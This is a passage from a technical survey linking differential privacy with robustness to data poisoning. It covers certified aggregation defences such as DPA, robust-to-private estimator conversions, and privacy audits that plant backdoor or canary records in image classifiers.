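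2. Show the teachers a photograph that isn't sensitive, count their votes for each label, and add random noise to the counts.
3. Train a "student" model on the winning labels, and release only the student.

Each person's record is in only one part, so it can change only one teacher's vote. Changing a vote lowers one count by one and raises another by one, and a moderate amount of noise hides this difference.

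*Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses the same split and vote, but no noise and no student. It assigns each training photograph to one of $k$ parts using a hash, a fixed rule that depends only on that photograph (here, the sum of its pixel values). A planted photograph therefore can't move the others to different parts. Training on each part is deterministic, with sorted data and a fixed random seed, so a model changes only if its own part changes.

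The certificate is then a matter of counting. Adding or deleting one photograph changes at most one vote, and a vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up reduces the gap by two. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the top two counts, the answer can't change under

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_A - n_B}{2} \right\rfloor$$

additions or deletions, minus a small correction when a tie would go to the runner-up. Replacing a photograph counts as two changes. With 1,200 models, of which 90% vote for Alice and 10% for Bob, the gap is 960 votes. The attacker can make 479 changes without even forcing a tie, compared with three in the group-privacy example.

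The company may not know whether its data is already poisoned, but the certificate still helps because it covers removing photographs as well as adding them. If the company sees a gap of 960 votes, removing any 479 photographs, including all the planted ones, would not change the answer.

PATE and DPA have quite different guarantees, despite sharing this design. PATE's guarantee holds for every training set, even when the teachers are evenly split, but every label it releases uses up some privacy. DPA can answer any number of questions, and its guarantee is absolute, but it only applies to photographs on which the vote is clear. DPA also provides no privacy, because if the models split 26 to 25, a single person's record can decide the answer, and without noise anyone who can query the system can see the effect.

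Levine and Feizi don't cite PATE, and they probably rediscovered its design independently. They trace their method to bagging, an old technique that trains models on random subsets of the data, and to their own earlier defence against altered images, which hides most of the pixels from each vote. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes PATE and a later voting defence for federated learning, where many participants train a model together, and suggests that PATE's architecture could also help against poisoning.

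The price of DPA is that each model sees very little data. Levine and Feizi's results show how much this matters:

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy without attack | Changes certified for at least half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs) | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
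| GTSRB (39,209 traffic signs) | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

Handwritten digits are easy enough to classify that 3,000 models, each trained on about 20 images and right only half the time, are right 93% of the time when they vote together. Nine changes are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and using more parts there reduces both accuracy and robustness because the models become too weak to produce a clear vote. An office face classifier with 40 photographs per employee would do worse, because each of 50 parts would hold, on average, less than one photograph of each person.

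*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes such votes as assuming that the number of poisoned samples is small relative to the whole dataset. But the certificate can never exceed half the number of parts, however large the dataset is.

The main obstacle seems to be that each model has too little labelled data. When the attacker can only change labels, every model can safely learn from all the images without their labels. Levine and Feizi use this approach to certify half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels, with 89% accuracy.

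Later methods get stronger guarantees from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data more finely and gives each piece to several models, and *Run-Off Election* (2023) improves the voting rule. However, *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to get a prediction right, no defence with $N$ examples can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned ones. If that is true, DPA with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and large improvements would have to come from learners that need less data.

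### Certificates against backdoors

A backdoor attacker tampers first with the training data and then with the photograph given to the classifier. DPA protects against only the first kind of tampering. Its certificate shows that the poisoned classifier gives the same answer as a clean one would for a photograph containing the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this helps only if the trigger can't fool a clean classifier by itself. Printed eyeglass frames, for example, can fool a clean classifier without any poisoning.

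*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, from May 2026, removes this assumption by certifying both changes together. It makes training random, usually with DP-SGD, and adds Gaussian noise to the submitted photograph. The two guarantees are hard to combine because the f-DP curves behind smoothing have a simple formula for combining Gaussian steps with each other, but not with DP-SGD, which trains on random batches. The framework therefore uses *privacy profiles*, which give the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$. A profile contains the same information as the f-DP curve, and existing privacy software can combine profiles numerically for almost any mixture of steps.

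The main theorem starts from estimates of how often the whole procedure, from training to answer, outputs the top label and the runner-up. It then uses the combined profile to calculate how far the first probability could fall and the second could rise under the allowed tampering. If the top label's probability is still higher, no attack within the limits can change the answer. For $R$ added or deleted records, the framework checks every split separately (all additions, one deletion and the rest additions, and so on), because a single bound for all of them would be looser.

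The framework also includes DPA, by treating it as a random procedure that picks one of $N$ parts and trains on it. If $R$ parts contain poison, the probability of picking one of them is $R/N$. The rest of the time, only the change to the photograph matters. When $\delta_b$ is the profile of the noise on the photograph, the combined profile is

$$\delta_c(\varepsilon) = \frac{R}{N} + \Big(1-\frac{R}{N}\Big)\,\delta_b(\varepsilon)$$

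If the photograph is unchanged, this is differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = R/N$. That would be a terrible privacy guarantee, since the procedure can reveal an entire part of the training data, but it is fine for robustness and recovers Levine and Feizi's rule of half the vote gap.

Under the formula, more of one kind of tampering leaves less protection against the other. In the smoothing example, with noise of 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the certified radius was 0.64. With 100 parts and the same vote, the radius falls to 0.59 if five parts contain poison, 0.42 if 20 do, and zero if 40 do.

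The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a network pretrained on ImageNet. They compare DP-SGD with DPA, using 100 partitions for DPA on CIFAR-10 and 100 to 200 on MNIST. The paper plots the results as curves rather than giving numbers. It reports higher certified accuracy for DP-SGD than earlier privacy accounting gave, but does not claim that DP-SGD generally outperforms DPA.

Neither DP-SGD nor DPA necessarily protects against more changed records. According to the paper, DP-SGD behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise at the settings used there. By a rough calculation from that approximation, eight epochs (passes through the data) of DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 would certify a 90% vote against about 26 changed records, while DPA with 100 parts would certify the same vote against 39. But the two methods' votes will differ, because each DP-SGD model trains with noise on all 50,000 images, while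 each DPA model trains without noise on about 500. DP-SGD also requires training many complete models to estimate the vote.

The paper corrects an error in *Enhancing the Antidote*, a 2023 paper by Liu and four co-authors that used group privacy to certify DP-SGD. If the clipping length is 1, $r$ poisoned records can shift the sum of the gradients by $r$, but the 2023 proof used a shift of only 1. The corrected bound therefore divides the noise level by $r$. For ten poisoned records, the old analysis overstated the defence's noise level by a factor of ten, so its certificates were too large.

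### Certificates for reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns to act from recordings of earlier behaviour, such as past games, without trying anything out itself. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained 50 such programs with differential privacy for each setting and certified two things. One is the action that most of them choose in a given situation, which works like the vote for Alice. The other is the average total reward. If rewards lie between 0 and $b$, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ describe privacy for a group of $r$ records, then poisoning $r$ records can't reduce the average reward $J$ below

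$$e^{-\varepsilon}\,(J - b\delta)$$

This applies Ma and colleagues' argument to a reward instead of a cost. Liu and colleagues also derive a version from Rényi divergence, and that version gave stronger guarantees in all their tests.

Their main comparison is with COPA, an earlier method that adapts DPA to reinforcement learning. In the Atari game Freeway, they certify that performance drops by less than half even if an attacker poisons 7.17% of the recorded games, against 0.008% for COPA. That comparison is hard to interpret because 0.008% of their 976 recorded games is less than a tenth of one game. COPA also certifies the reward of particular playthroughs, and in Freeway it can follow them for only 400 of 2,000 steps.

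The action certificates allow a fairer comparison, at noise levels where both methods score about equally well without an attack. In Freeway, the privacy-based method certified against an average of 58.7 poisoned games, compared with 10.1 for COPA. In Breakout, the averages were much closer, at 7.6 and 6.6. These figures may also be too high, because the paper builds on the group's 2023 work and uses the same type of private training, though it is unclear whether the error in that work carries over.

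More noise enlarges the certificates but worsens play. The tradeoff is good in Freeway, where the average reward of one of the two learning algorithms fell from 20.1 without noise to 16.0 at the highest noise level, and the average certificate at that level covered 102 of the 976 games. In Breakout, the other algorithm's reward fell from 389 to 103, and the average certificate still covered only about 22 of 3,648 games.

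## Theorems that convert outlier-resistant estimators into private ones and back

The theorems in the last two sections derive protection against tampering from privacy. Researchers can also work in the other direction and make a tamper-resistant algorithm private. They understand this conversion best for *estimators*, algorithms that compute a number or a list of numbers, such as an average, from data.

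### The mean and the median

Suppose the company with the face classifier wants to publish a typical salary for its eleven employees. They earn 31, 34, 36, 38, 40, 41, 43, 45, 48, 52 and 54 thousand dollars. The mean is 42 and the median, the middle value, is 41. If someone types 5,400 instead of 54, the mean jumps to 528, but the median stays at 41.

Robust statistics, which goes back to work by John Tukey and Peter Huber in the 1960s, studies estimators that stay accurate when some of the records are wrong. In a common version of the problem, an attacker looks at $n$ records from a well-behaved distribution and replaces a fraction $\eta$ of them with anything. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2025) states that for data from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the median's error is then at most about $1/\sqrt{n} + \eta$. The first term is ordinary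 sampling error and the second comes from the corruption. With 10,000 records, of which 1% are corrupted, each term is 0.01. The mean's error has no such limit, because a single corrupted record can move the mean any distance.

This seems to provide half of what privacy requires, since one person's record has little effect on the median. But publishing the exact median isn't private, because it reveals one person's salary, 41.

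### Propose-test-release

The standard way to make a number private is to add noise in proportion to the most that changing one record could ever change it. For the median, that maximum is large. If six people earn 0 and five earn 100, the median is 0, and changing one salary can move it to 100. In the company's actual list, one change can only move the median to somewhere between 40 and 43. But if the noise were fitted to the actual list, the amount of noise would reveal something about the salaries.

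Dwork and Lei (2008), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, solved this problem with a method they called *propose-test-release*. For the median, it works as follows:

1. **Propose** a limit $h$ on how far one record can move the median. Dwork and Lei use $h = s/n^{1/3}$, where $s$ is a private estimate of the width of the middle half of the data.
2. **Test** the limit. Divide the number line into bins of width $h$, and count how many records would have to change to move the median out of its bin. One person's record can change this count by at most one, so adding noise of scale $1/\varepsilon$ makes the count private. The test succeeds if the noisy count is above $1 + (\ln n)^2$. If it fails, try again with the bins shifted by half a width, in case the median was close to an edge.
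3. **Release** the median plus noise of scale $h/\varepsilon$ if either test succeeded. Otherwise, output "No Reply".

If the true count is two or more, no single record can move the median out of its bin, so noise proportional to the bin's width is enough to hide the change. If the true count is only one, the test succeeds only when its noise exceeds $(\ln n)^2$. With 1,000 records and $\varepsilon = 1$, the probability of this is about $10^{-21}$, so the guarantee needs a nonzero but tiny $\delta$.

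The method needs a fair amount of data. With bins of width 4, changing two of the eleven salaries can move the median out of the bin from 40 to 44, but the noisy count has to exceed 6.7, so the company would almost always get "No Reply". In larger datasets the count grows much faster than the threshold, and Dwork and Lei proved that the chance of "No Reply" approaches zero for well-behaved distributions. They also argue that a refusal is often no great loss, because an estimate of the data's spread that would double if one record were deleted doesn't describe the dataset as a whole.

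Dwork and Lei made private versions of several other robust estimators, including one for linear regression. Asi and colleagues note, however, that propose-test-release as a general method has larger error than their own conversion, by a factor of about $1/\varepsilon$.

### A conversion for any robust estimator

Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, and Asi and colleagues independently found the same general conversion. It gives every candidate answer $t$ a score, which is the smallest number of records that someone would have to change to make the robust estimator output $t$. It then picks an answer at random, with probability

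$$\Pr[t] \;\propto\; e^{-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{score}(t)/2}$$

Take the eleven salaries again, and let the candidates be the whole numbers from 0 to 100. The median itself has a score of 0. To make the median 45, someone could raise the two lowest salaries above 45, so 45 has a score of 2. Six changes can produce any median, because six is a majority of eleven. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the probabilities are:

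| Changes needed | Candidate answers | Probability of an answer from this group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 31.0% |
| 1 | 40, 42, 43 | 34.2% |
| 2 | 38, 39, 44, 45 | 16.8% |
| 3 | 36, 37, 46 to 48 | 7.7% |
| 4 | 34, 35, 49 to 52 | 3.4% |
| 5 | 31 to 33, 53, 54 | 1.0% |
| 6 | the other 77 numbers | 5.9% |

The privacy proof is short. Changing one person's salary changes every score by at most one, so it changes each weight by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. The sum of the weights, which turns them into probabilities, also changes by at most that factor. No answer's probability can therefore change by more than $e^{\varepsilon}$. (Hopkins and colleagues leave out the 2 in the exponent and get a guarantee of $2\varepsilon$ for the same method.)

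This proof doesn't use robustness, so the conversion would make even the mean private, but the result would be useless. Changing one record can produce any mean, so every candidate except 42 would have a score of 1, and the correct answer would come out only 2.6% of the time. Robustness makes the private answer accurate because answers far from the truth then require changing many records.

The private median also keeps its resistance to bad data. If someone types 5,400 instead of 54, the probability of an answer between 38 and 45 falls only from 82% to 77%.

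With only eleven records and $\varepsilon = 1$, the answer lies outside the range of the actual salaries 37% of the time. With 1,100 salaries spread the same way, an answer outside the range would require about 550 changes, so it would practically never occur.

For the general accuracy theorem, the difficulty is that bad answers have small weights but there may be a great many of them. If the answer is a list of $d$ numbers, its possible size is limited to $R$, and $\alpha_0$ is the resolution, there are roughly $(R/\alpha_0+1)^d$ candidates. Asi and colleagues calculate how many changes make the weights small enough to outweigh this:

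$$K = \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(d\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{R}{\alpha_0}+1\Big) + \ln\frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

If the robust estimator has an error of at most $\alpha$ after an attacker corrupts $K$ records, the private one has an error of at most $4\alpha$, except with probability $2\beta$. For a single number with $R/\alpha_0 = 100$, $\beta = 1\%$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, $K$ is about 18, which the median of 1,000 records can easily tolerate. For a list of 100 numbers, $K$ is about 930.

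The limit $R$ is needed because, with infinitely many candidates, those with a score of 6 would outweigh the rest. Both groups can remove the limit by allowing a small $\delta$. Their modified methods first run a private test, similar to the one in propose-test-release, and then exclude candidates with high scores. In Hopkins and colleagues' version, the privacy proof now also relies on the estimator's robustness, so on every dataset the estimator must either be stable or return no answer.

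Asi and colleagues proved that the conversion is essentially optimal for estimates of a single number. Under mild conditions, the smallest error that any $\varepsilon$-private estimator can achieve equals, up to a constant factor, the smallest error that any robust estimator can achieve with about $\ln(n)/\varepsilon$ corrupted records. For estimates of $d$ numbers, these two errors can differ by a factor of about $d$.

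Hopkins and colleagues give an example where the general theorem overestimates how many records are needed. For estimating each of $d$ averages to within $\alpha$, the theorem requires about $d/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ records, but a careful analysis of a particular robust estimator reduces the dependence on $d$ to about $d^{2/3}$. So an optimal robust estimator does not automatically yield an optimal private one.

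### From privacy back to robustness

The reverse direction uses the same group-privacy bound as Ma and colleagues' limit on poisoning. If an attacker changes $k$ records, a private estimator's probability $\beta$ of giving a bad answer grows to at most $e^{\varepsilon k}\beta$. Changing $1/\varepsilon$ records multiplies that probability by at most $e$, or about 2.7, so a private estimator automatically tolerates about $1/\varepsilon$ corrupted records. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1\%$, ten corrupted records raise the risk of a bad answer to at most about 2.7%. The bound reaches 100% at about 46 records and no longer provides any guarantee.

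Robust statisticians usually want an estimator to tolerate corruption in a fixed fraction of the data, which is a much larger number of records. *Privacy Induces Robustness* (Georgiev and Hopkins, 2022) showed that some private estimators do this. An estimator with failure probability $\beta$ tolerates about $\ln(1/\beta)/\varepsilon$ corrupted records, so it tolerates more as failures become rarer. But tolerating corruption in 5% of 10,000 records at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ requires $\beta$ to be well below $e^{-50}$ (about $2\times10^{-22}$).

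Running a randomized algorithm several times normally makes failure rarer, but each run on private data leaks more information. The best private estimators often have tiny failure probabilities without repetition. For example, the amount of data they need to estimate the mean of a $d$-dimensional Gaussian with failure probability $\beta$ grows with $d + \ln(1/\beta)$, so reducing $\beta$ to $e^{-d}$ only about doubles that amount.

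This result also requires $\delta$ to be zero or extremely small. With the common choice of $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem covers only about 115 records, however small $\beta$ is.

### Why robust and private are not the same

Even a small difference in an estimator's output can violate privacy. For example, an estimator that outputs the median salary, but adds 0.001 if a certain employee earns more than 50, is practically as robust as the median but reveals information about that employee's salary.

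Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker (2021), in *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations*, point out that a private estimator has to be insensitive to ordinary records as well as to outliers. It also has to protect the people in unusual datasets, such as the one with six salaries of 0 and five of 100, which a robust statistician can treat as too unlikely to worry about.

The conversion deals with both problems by adding randomness and by counting changes in a way that works for any dataset, but it requires a lot of computation. Sorting a list of salaries is enough to find every score. In many dimensions there is no such shortcut, and a direct implementation has to search all the datasets that someone could create by changing records. Asi and colleagues say that their conversion preserves accuracy but not running time, and leave open whether a general conversion could preserve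 both.

Robust statistics had the same problem for decades. According to Kamath, until 2016 every robust method for estimating a mean in many dimensions either took exponential time or had an error that grew with the number of dimensions. The Tukey median, a natural extension of the median to several dimensions, is NP-hard to compute, so researchers don't expect to find a fast general algorithm for it.

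Efficient private versions followed within a few years. Kothari and colleagues showed how to convert robust estimators that satisfy certain extra conditions into private ones. For a $d$-dimensional Gaussian with unknown mean and covariance, their method needed about $d^8$ records. Hopkins and colleagues reduced this to about $d^2$, which is close to the minimum. In ten dimensions, that is a reduction from 100 million records to 100, ignoring constants and the other parameters. Hopkins and colleagues' algorithm uses the *sum-of-squares* method, which replaces a hard search with an easier optimization problem whose solution is still good enough for the proof. It runs in polynomial time, but it may be slow in practice because the optimization problems are large.

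Some of the remaining slowness is probably unavoidable. A fast private estimator that almost never fails would also be a fast robust estimator, and evidence suggests that no such estimator exists for some problems. Georgiev and Hopkins use this argument for estimating a list of $d$ averages, only $k$ of which are nonzero. Slow private algorithms need about $k\log d$ records for this problem, while fast ones that almost never fail need about $k^2$, assuming a variant of a well-known conjecture about finding hidden patterns in random graphs.

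Researchers can also use the argument to show that private algorithms need more data than non-private ones, even with unlimited running time. For example, testing whether the $d$ coordinates of Gaussian data are independent with variance 1, or far from it, takes about $d$ records without privacy, while a private test that almost never fails needs about $d^2$.

### Results from 2026

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, applied the conversion to problems where the analyst already has some idea of the answer. For example, a company might know roughly what the average salary in its industry is. The best estimate combines this knowledge with the mean of the company's own records, so the private algorithm has to estimate the mean of those records, not just the mean of the population they came from.

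The conversion needs a robust estimator, but the mean of the records is the standard example of a non-robust estimate. Chen and colleagues solve this by using the corrupted dataset to estimate what the mean was before the corruption. This is possible when the clean data come from a bell curve, because the algorithm can look for a large subset of the records that behaves as bell-curve data should.

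They obtained the first polynomial-time private algorithms for mean estimation and linear regression whose error approaches the best possible without privacy. They also found a gap between fast and slow algorithms. When the prior knowledge is about as informative as the data, privacy adds an error of about $d/(\varepsilon n)$ for a slow algorithm, while their fast one has an additional term of about $d^{3/4}/(\varepsilon^{1/2}n^{3/4})$. With 100 dimensions, 10,000 records and $\varepsilon = 1$, these two terms are 0.01 and 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the ordinary sampling error is about 0.1. Evidence that no fast algorithm can do better for mean estimation comes from the *low-degree* framework, which rules out a broad class of algorithms but not all.

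Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, studied a kind of robustness closer to what privacy needs. Ordinary robustness limits how far the answer on corrupted data can be from the truth, while *empirical sensitivity* measures how far it is from the answer on the clean dataset. If an attacker changes one of 10,000 records, the usual guarantee for the median only shows that the answer moves by no more than about 0.01, the size of the sampling error, but it typically moves by only about 0.0001.

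In higher dimensions, such stability has a limit. For data from a $d$-dimensional bell curve, Iverson and colleagues proved that any estimator of the mean with near-optimal accuracy has an empirical sensitivity of at least about

$$\eta + \sqrt{\eta d/n}$$

The second term exists because an accurate estimator has to respond to its data. If someone replaces a fraction of the records with fresh ones from the same distribution, the answer has to change slightly, even though none of the new records is bad. With 100 dimensions and 10,000 records, changing one record must be able to move the answer by about 0.001. An estimator based on the Bayesian work by Chen and colleagues matches the limit up to logarithmic factors but is not efficient to compute. The new measure is closely related to the scores in the privacy conversion, though Iverson and colleagues think researchers don't yet fully understand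 the connection.

### How far this reaches towards deep networks

The general conversion is currently almost useless for deep networks. In the formula for $K$, $d$ would be the number of weights. For a small network with a million weights, and with $R/\alpha_0 = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the training algorithm would have to tolerate about 9 million corrupted records. ImageNet has only a little over a million photographs, so training on it cannot meet the theorem's condition.

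More data would not solve the other problems. The theorem measures accuracy by distance from a true set of parameters, but two networks with very different weights can behave identically. Computing a score would also require finding the smallest number of photographs that must change for training to produce a given set of weights, and nobody knows how to do that for a deep network.

Linear models are a more realistic target. A company could take a network that someone else trained on public data, keep its weights fixed, and fit only a linear model to its outputs, which would reduce $d$ to perhaps a thousand. Asi and colleagues and Chen and colleagues cover linear regression, but they assume that the inputs follow a bell curve, and a network's outputs may not.

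The reverse direction, from privacy to robustness, applies to deep networks without these difficulties because it uses only the privacy guarantee. But the group-privacy bound weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned photographs, so at the usual privacy levels the result covers a few of them at most.

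## Audits that measure privacy guarantees with planted records

The theorems so far take $\varepsilon$ as given. In practice, $\varepsilon$ comes from a proof about an algorithm, and the program a company runs may implement it incorrectly. The proof may also be loose, so training leaks much less than $\varepsilon$ allows. Privacy researchers investigate both possibilities with audits, and built some of their best auditing tools from attacks on robustness.

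### From an attack to a lower bound

Differential privacy limits every membership inference attack through the inequality $\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$. An auditor uses it in reverse, by measuring an attack's two rates and solving for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that permits them:

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose an auditor trains the office face classifier many times and includes a certain canary photograph in half of the runs. The attack detects the canary in 20% of the models that trained on it and wrongly reports it in 1% of the others. If $\delta$ is negligible, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 20$, or about 3. A company that claimed $\varepsilon = 1$ would be wrong, because $\varepsilon = 1$ would limit any attack to a true positive rate of 2.7% at that false positive rate.

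The two rates are only estimates, so auditors usually account for the uncertainty with the Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives the range of true rates compatible with an observed count. They take the bottom of the range for the true positive rate and the top for the false positive rate. With 1,000 models of each kind and 95% confidence, these are 17.6% and 1.8%, so the bound falls from 3 to about 2.3. With only 100 models of each kind, it falls to 0.84, which no longer contradicts the company's claim.

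The number of models also limits how high the bound can go. Even an attack that is right every time in 1,000 trials can't establish an $\varepsilon$ above 5.60 at 95% confidence.

If the lower bound exceeds the proved $\varepsilon$, the proof or the program is wrong, apart from a small chance of a statistical fluke. Tramèr and five co-authors presented a case study of auditing for such errors in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022). *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) predicts that these errors will become more common as less expert users start writing private training code.

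### A backdoor that survives clipping

Differential privacy covers every possible record, so an auditor may plant whichever record is easiest to detect. Robustness researchers already knew how to make a few training records change a model noticeably. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, therefore turned backdoor poisoning into an auditing tool. Ma and colleagues had used group privacy to limit what poisoning can do. Jagielski and colleagues used the same inequality to infer $\varepsilon$ from what poisoning does. If a test for the backdoor succeeds on a share $p_1$ of the models trained with $k$ poisoned records, and on a share $p_0$ of those trained without them, then (for $\delta = 0$)

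$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

They first tried a standard backdoor, a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the corner of an image. On pictures of clothing, it gave a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.11, even when they clipped the gradients but added no noise. Training without noise has no finite $\varepsilon$, so an auditor who took 0.11 as the true value would have mistaken an unprotected model for a very private one.

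Clipping defeated the backdoor. In logistic regression, the simplest model they tested, a poisoned image $x_p$ with label $y_p$ has the gradient

$$\ell'(w\cdot x_p + b,\; y_p)\; x_p$$

A standard backdoor makes the factor $\ell'$ large, so a few images move the weights a long way. Clipping removes that advantage by shortening the gradient, which leaves only the gradient's direction to improve. If ordinary images already move the weights back and forth along that direction, the poison's effect is hard to distinguish from theirs.

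Their redesigned attack, *ClipBKD*, looks for a quiet direction:

1. Find the direction in which the training data varies least, using a singular value decomposition.
2. Create an image along that direction, scale it to about the size of the other images, and give it the label that the model considers least likely.
3. Replace $k$ random training records with copies of this image, where $k$ is 1, 2, 4 or 8.
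4. Train 500 models on the clean data and 500 on the poisoned data. Use them to choose a threshold that separates the two groups by their response to the poison image.
5. Train another 500 models of each kind, apply the threshold, and compute the lower bound with 99% confidence.

The threshold has to be tested on a second batch of models because it would partly fit chance differences in the first batch, where it was chosen. One measurement therefore takes 2,000 models, and Jagielski and colleagues kept the computation manageable by using logistic regression and networks with only 32 neurons in their hidden layer.

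For a network trained on shopping records with a proved $\varepsilon$ of 4, ClipBKD measured an $\varepsilon$ of 0.46, while ordinary membership inference measured 0.04. Most proved values were less than 12.3 times the measured ones, and the smallest ratio was 6.6. Earlier theoretical work had lowered the proved $\varepsilon$ of DP-SGD more than 1,000-fold from the simplest analysis. The audits showed that no future proof could lower it that much again in these settings.

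Measured leakage also varied a lot between training runs with the same proved $\varepsilon$. In the clothing task with $\varepsilon = 4$, the lower bound ranged from 0.02 to 0.89, depending on the clipping length and on how random the starting weights were. The models were about equally accurate. The standard proof does not depend on either setting, so it may be possible to prove a better guarantee for some of these models.

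### Attackers with more access

A tenfold gap could mean that the proof is loose or that the attack is weak. To find out which, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, audited DP-SGD with six increasingly powerful attackers, the last of which had every power that the proof allows.

Their weakest attacker queries the finished model about an ordinary record. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with a proved $\varepsilon$ of 4, this attack had a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, which gave a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ of 0.31. The raw rates give an estimate of about 2.1, so roughly half the gap between 0.31 and 4 came from statistical uncertainty.

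The next attacker plants a record made with an adversarial example algorithm. It trains shadow models and then changes an image's pixels, step by step, to increase their average loss. Unlike the eyeglass attack, it isn't limited to part of the image. The result is so unusual that training on it changes the model more than an ordinary image would. It increased the measured leakage on all three datasets. (In this audit the poison is itself the record to detect, while other attacks use poison to make somebody else's record leak.)

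Letting the attacker see every intermediate model helped surprisingly little. Letting it change the planted record at every training step helped more, raising the lower bound on $\varepsilon$ for shopping records from 0.25 to 0.37, compared with a proved $\varepsilon$ of 2. Another attacker inserts a gradient directly instead of a photograph. It picks weights that barely change during normal training, pushes half of them up and half down, and looks for that pattern afterwards.

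The strongest attacker also designs the rest of the dataset. It gives every ordinary record the label that the untrained network already predicts, so these records produce no gradient, and sets the learning rate to zero so that the network never changes and their gradients stay at zero. Only the privacy noise then obscures the planted gradient. This attack measured an epsilon of 3.6, compared with a proved upper bound of 4.

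The proof is therefore nearly exact for the attacker it assumes, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ for the same algorithm would require new assumptions about what attackers can do. Setting the learning rate to zero is unrealistic for anyone training a useful model, but some of the attacker's other powers are realistic in federated learning, where participants submit their own gradients and see the intermediate models. If a company releases only the finished model, the true leakage may be much smaller than the proof allows. But the low measurements for weaker attackers can't establish that, because somebody may find a better attack.

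*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr et al., 2023) reports tight privacy estimates on standard benchmark datasets. According to *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023), the method audits the individual steps of DP-SGD, so one training run supplies many observations. Its strongest canary, the *Dirac canary*, is a gradient that is zero except at one random weight.

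The 2023 audit also uses the trade-off curves of $f$-DP to derive a larger $\varepsilon$ from the same error rates. If the privacy noise produces the Gaussian curve $G_\mu$, one measured point on the curve determines $\mu$, which determines $\varepsilon$ for any $\delta$. In the office example, a true positive rate of 20% at a false positive rate of 1% gives $\mu \approx 1.48$. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\varepsilon$ is then about 7, compared with 3 from the basic formula (both before the correction for sampling error). The larger value is valid only if the true curve has the assumed shape.

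### Many canaries in one training run

Hundreds or thousands of training runs are out of the question for a large model. Even for the small models that Nasr and colleagues used, the weakest of their six attacks took 3,000 hours of GPU time. Steinke and colleagues showed how to replace many runs with many canaries:

1. Prepare $m$ canaries and flip a fair coin for each one to decide whether to include it.
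2. Train one model on the included canaries and the rest of the data.
3. Give each canary a score that should be higher if the model trained on it, such as how much its loss fell during training.
4. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and make no guess for those in between.
5. Convert the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

The obvious analysis would use group privacy, which is useless here because it would multiply $\varepsilon$ by the number of canaries. Steinke and colleagues avoided this by using the independence of the coin flips. Before training, the odds that a given canary is included are 1 to 1. With $\delta = 0$, the trained model can change these odds by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, even for someone who knows all the earlier coin flips. Each guess is therefore correct with probability at most

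$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

which is 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 98.2% for $\varepsilon = 4$. The total number of correct guesses can't do better than a series of independent guesses with that success rate. If an auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right, the bound is about 1.6 at 95% confidence.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries, which were planted as gradients, and an attacker who saw every training step. The lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for proved values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the canaries reduced accuracy slightly, from 78% to 76%.

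The bounds were much weaker when the auditor could only plant canary images and see the final model. Using too few canaries gave too little evidence, but the model could not memorize them all if there were too many. Adding ordinary training data weakened the bounds further.

Better attacks can't fully close the gap between the method's lower bound on $\varepsilon$ and the true value. Steinke and colleagues simulated an algorithm that adds Gaussian noise to $+1$ or $-1$ for each of 100,000 records, depending on whether the record was included, and releases the results. The exact $\varepsilon$ was 4.38 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, but the best lower bound was 2.675, even though 1,439 of the 1,510 guesses were correct. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) also points out that the method isn't tight for Gaussian noise, even with carefully tuned parameters.

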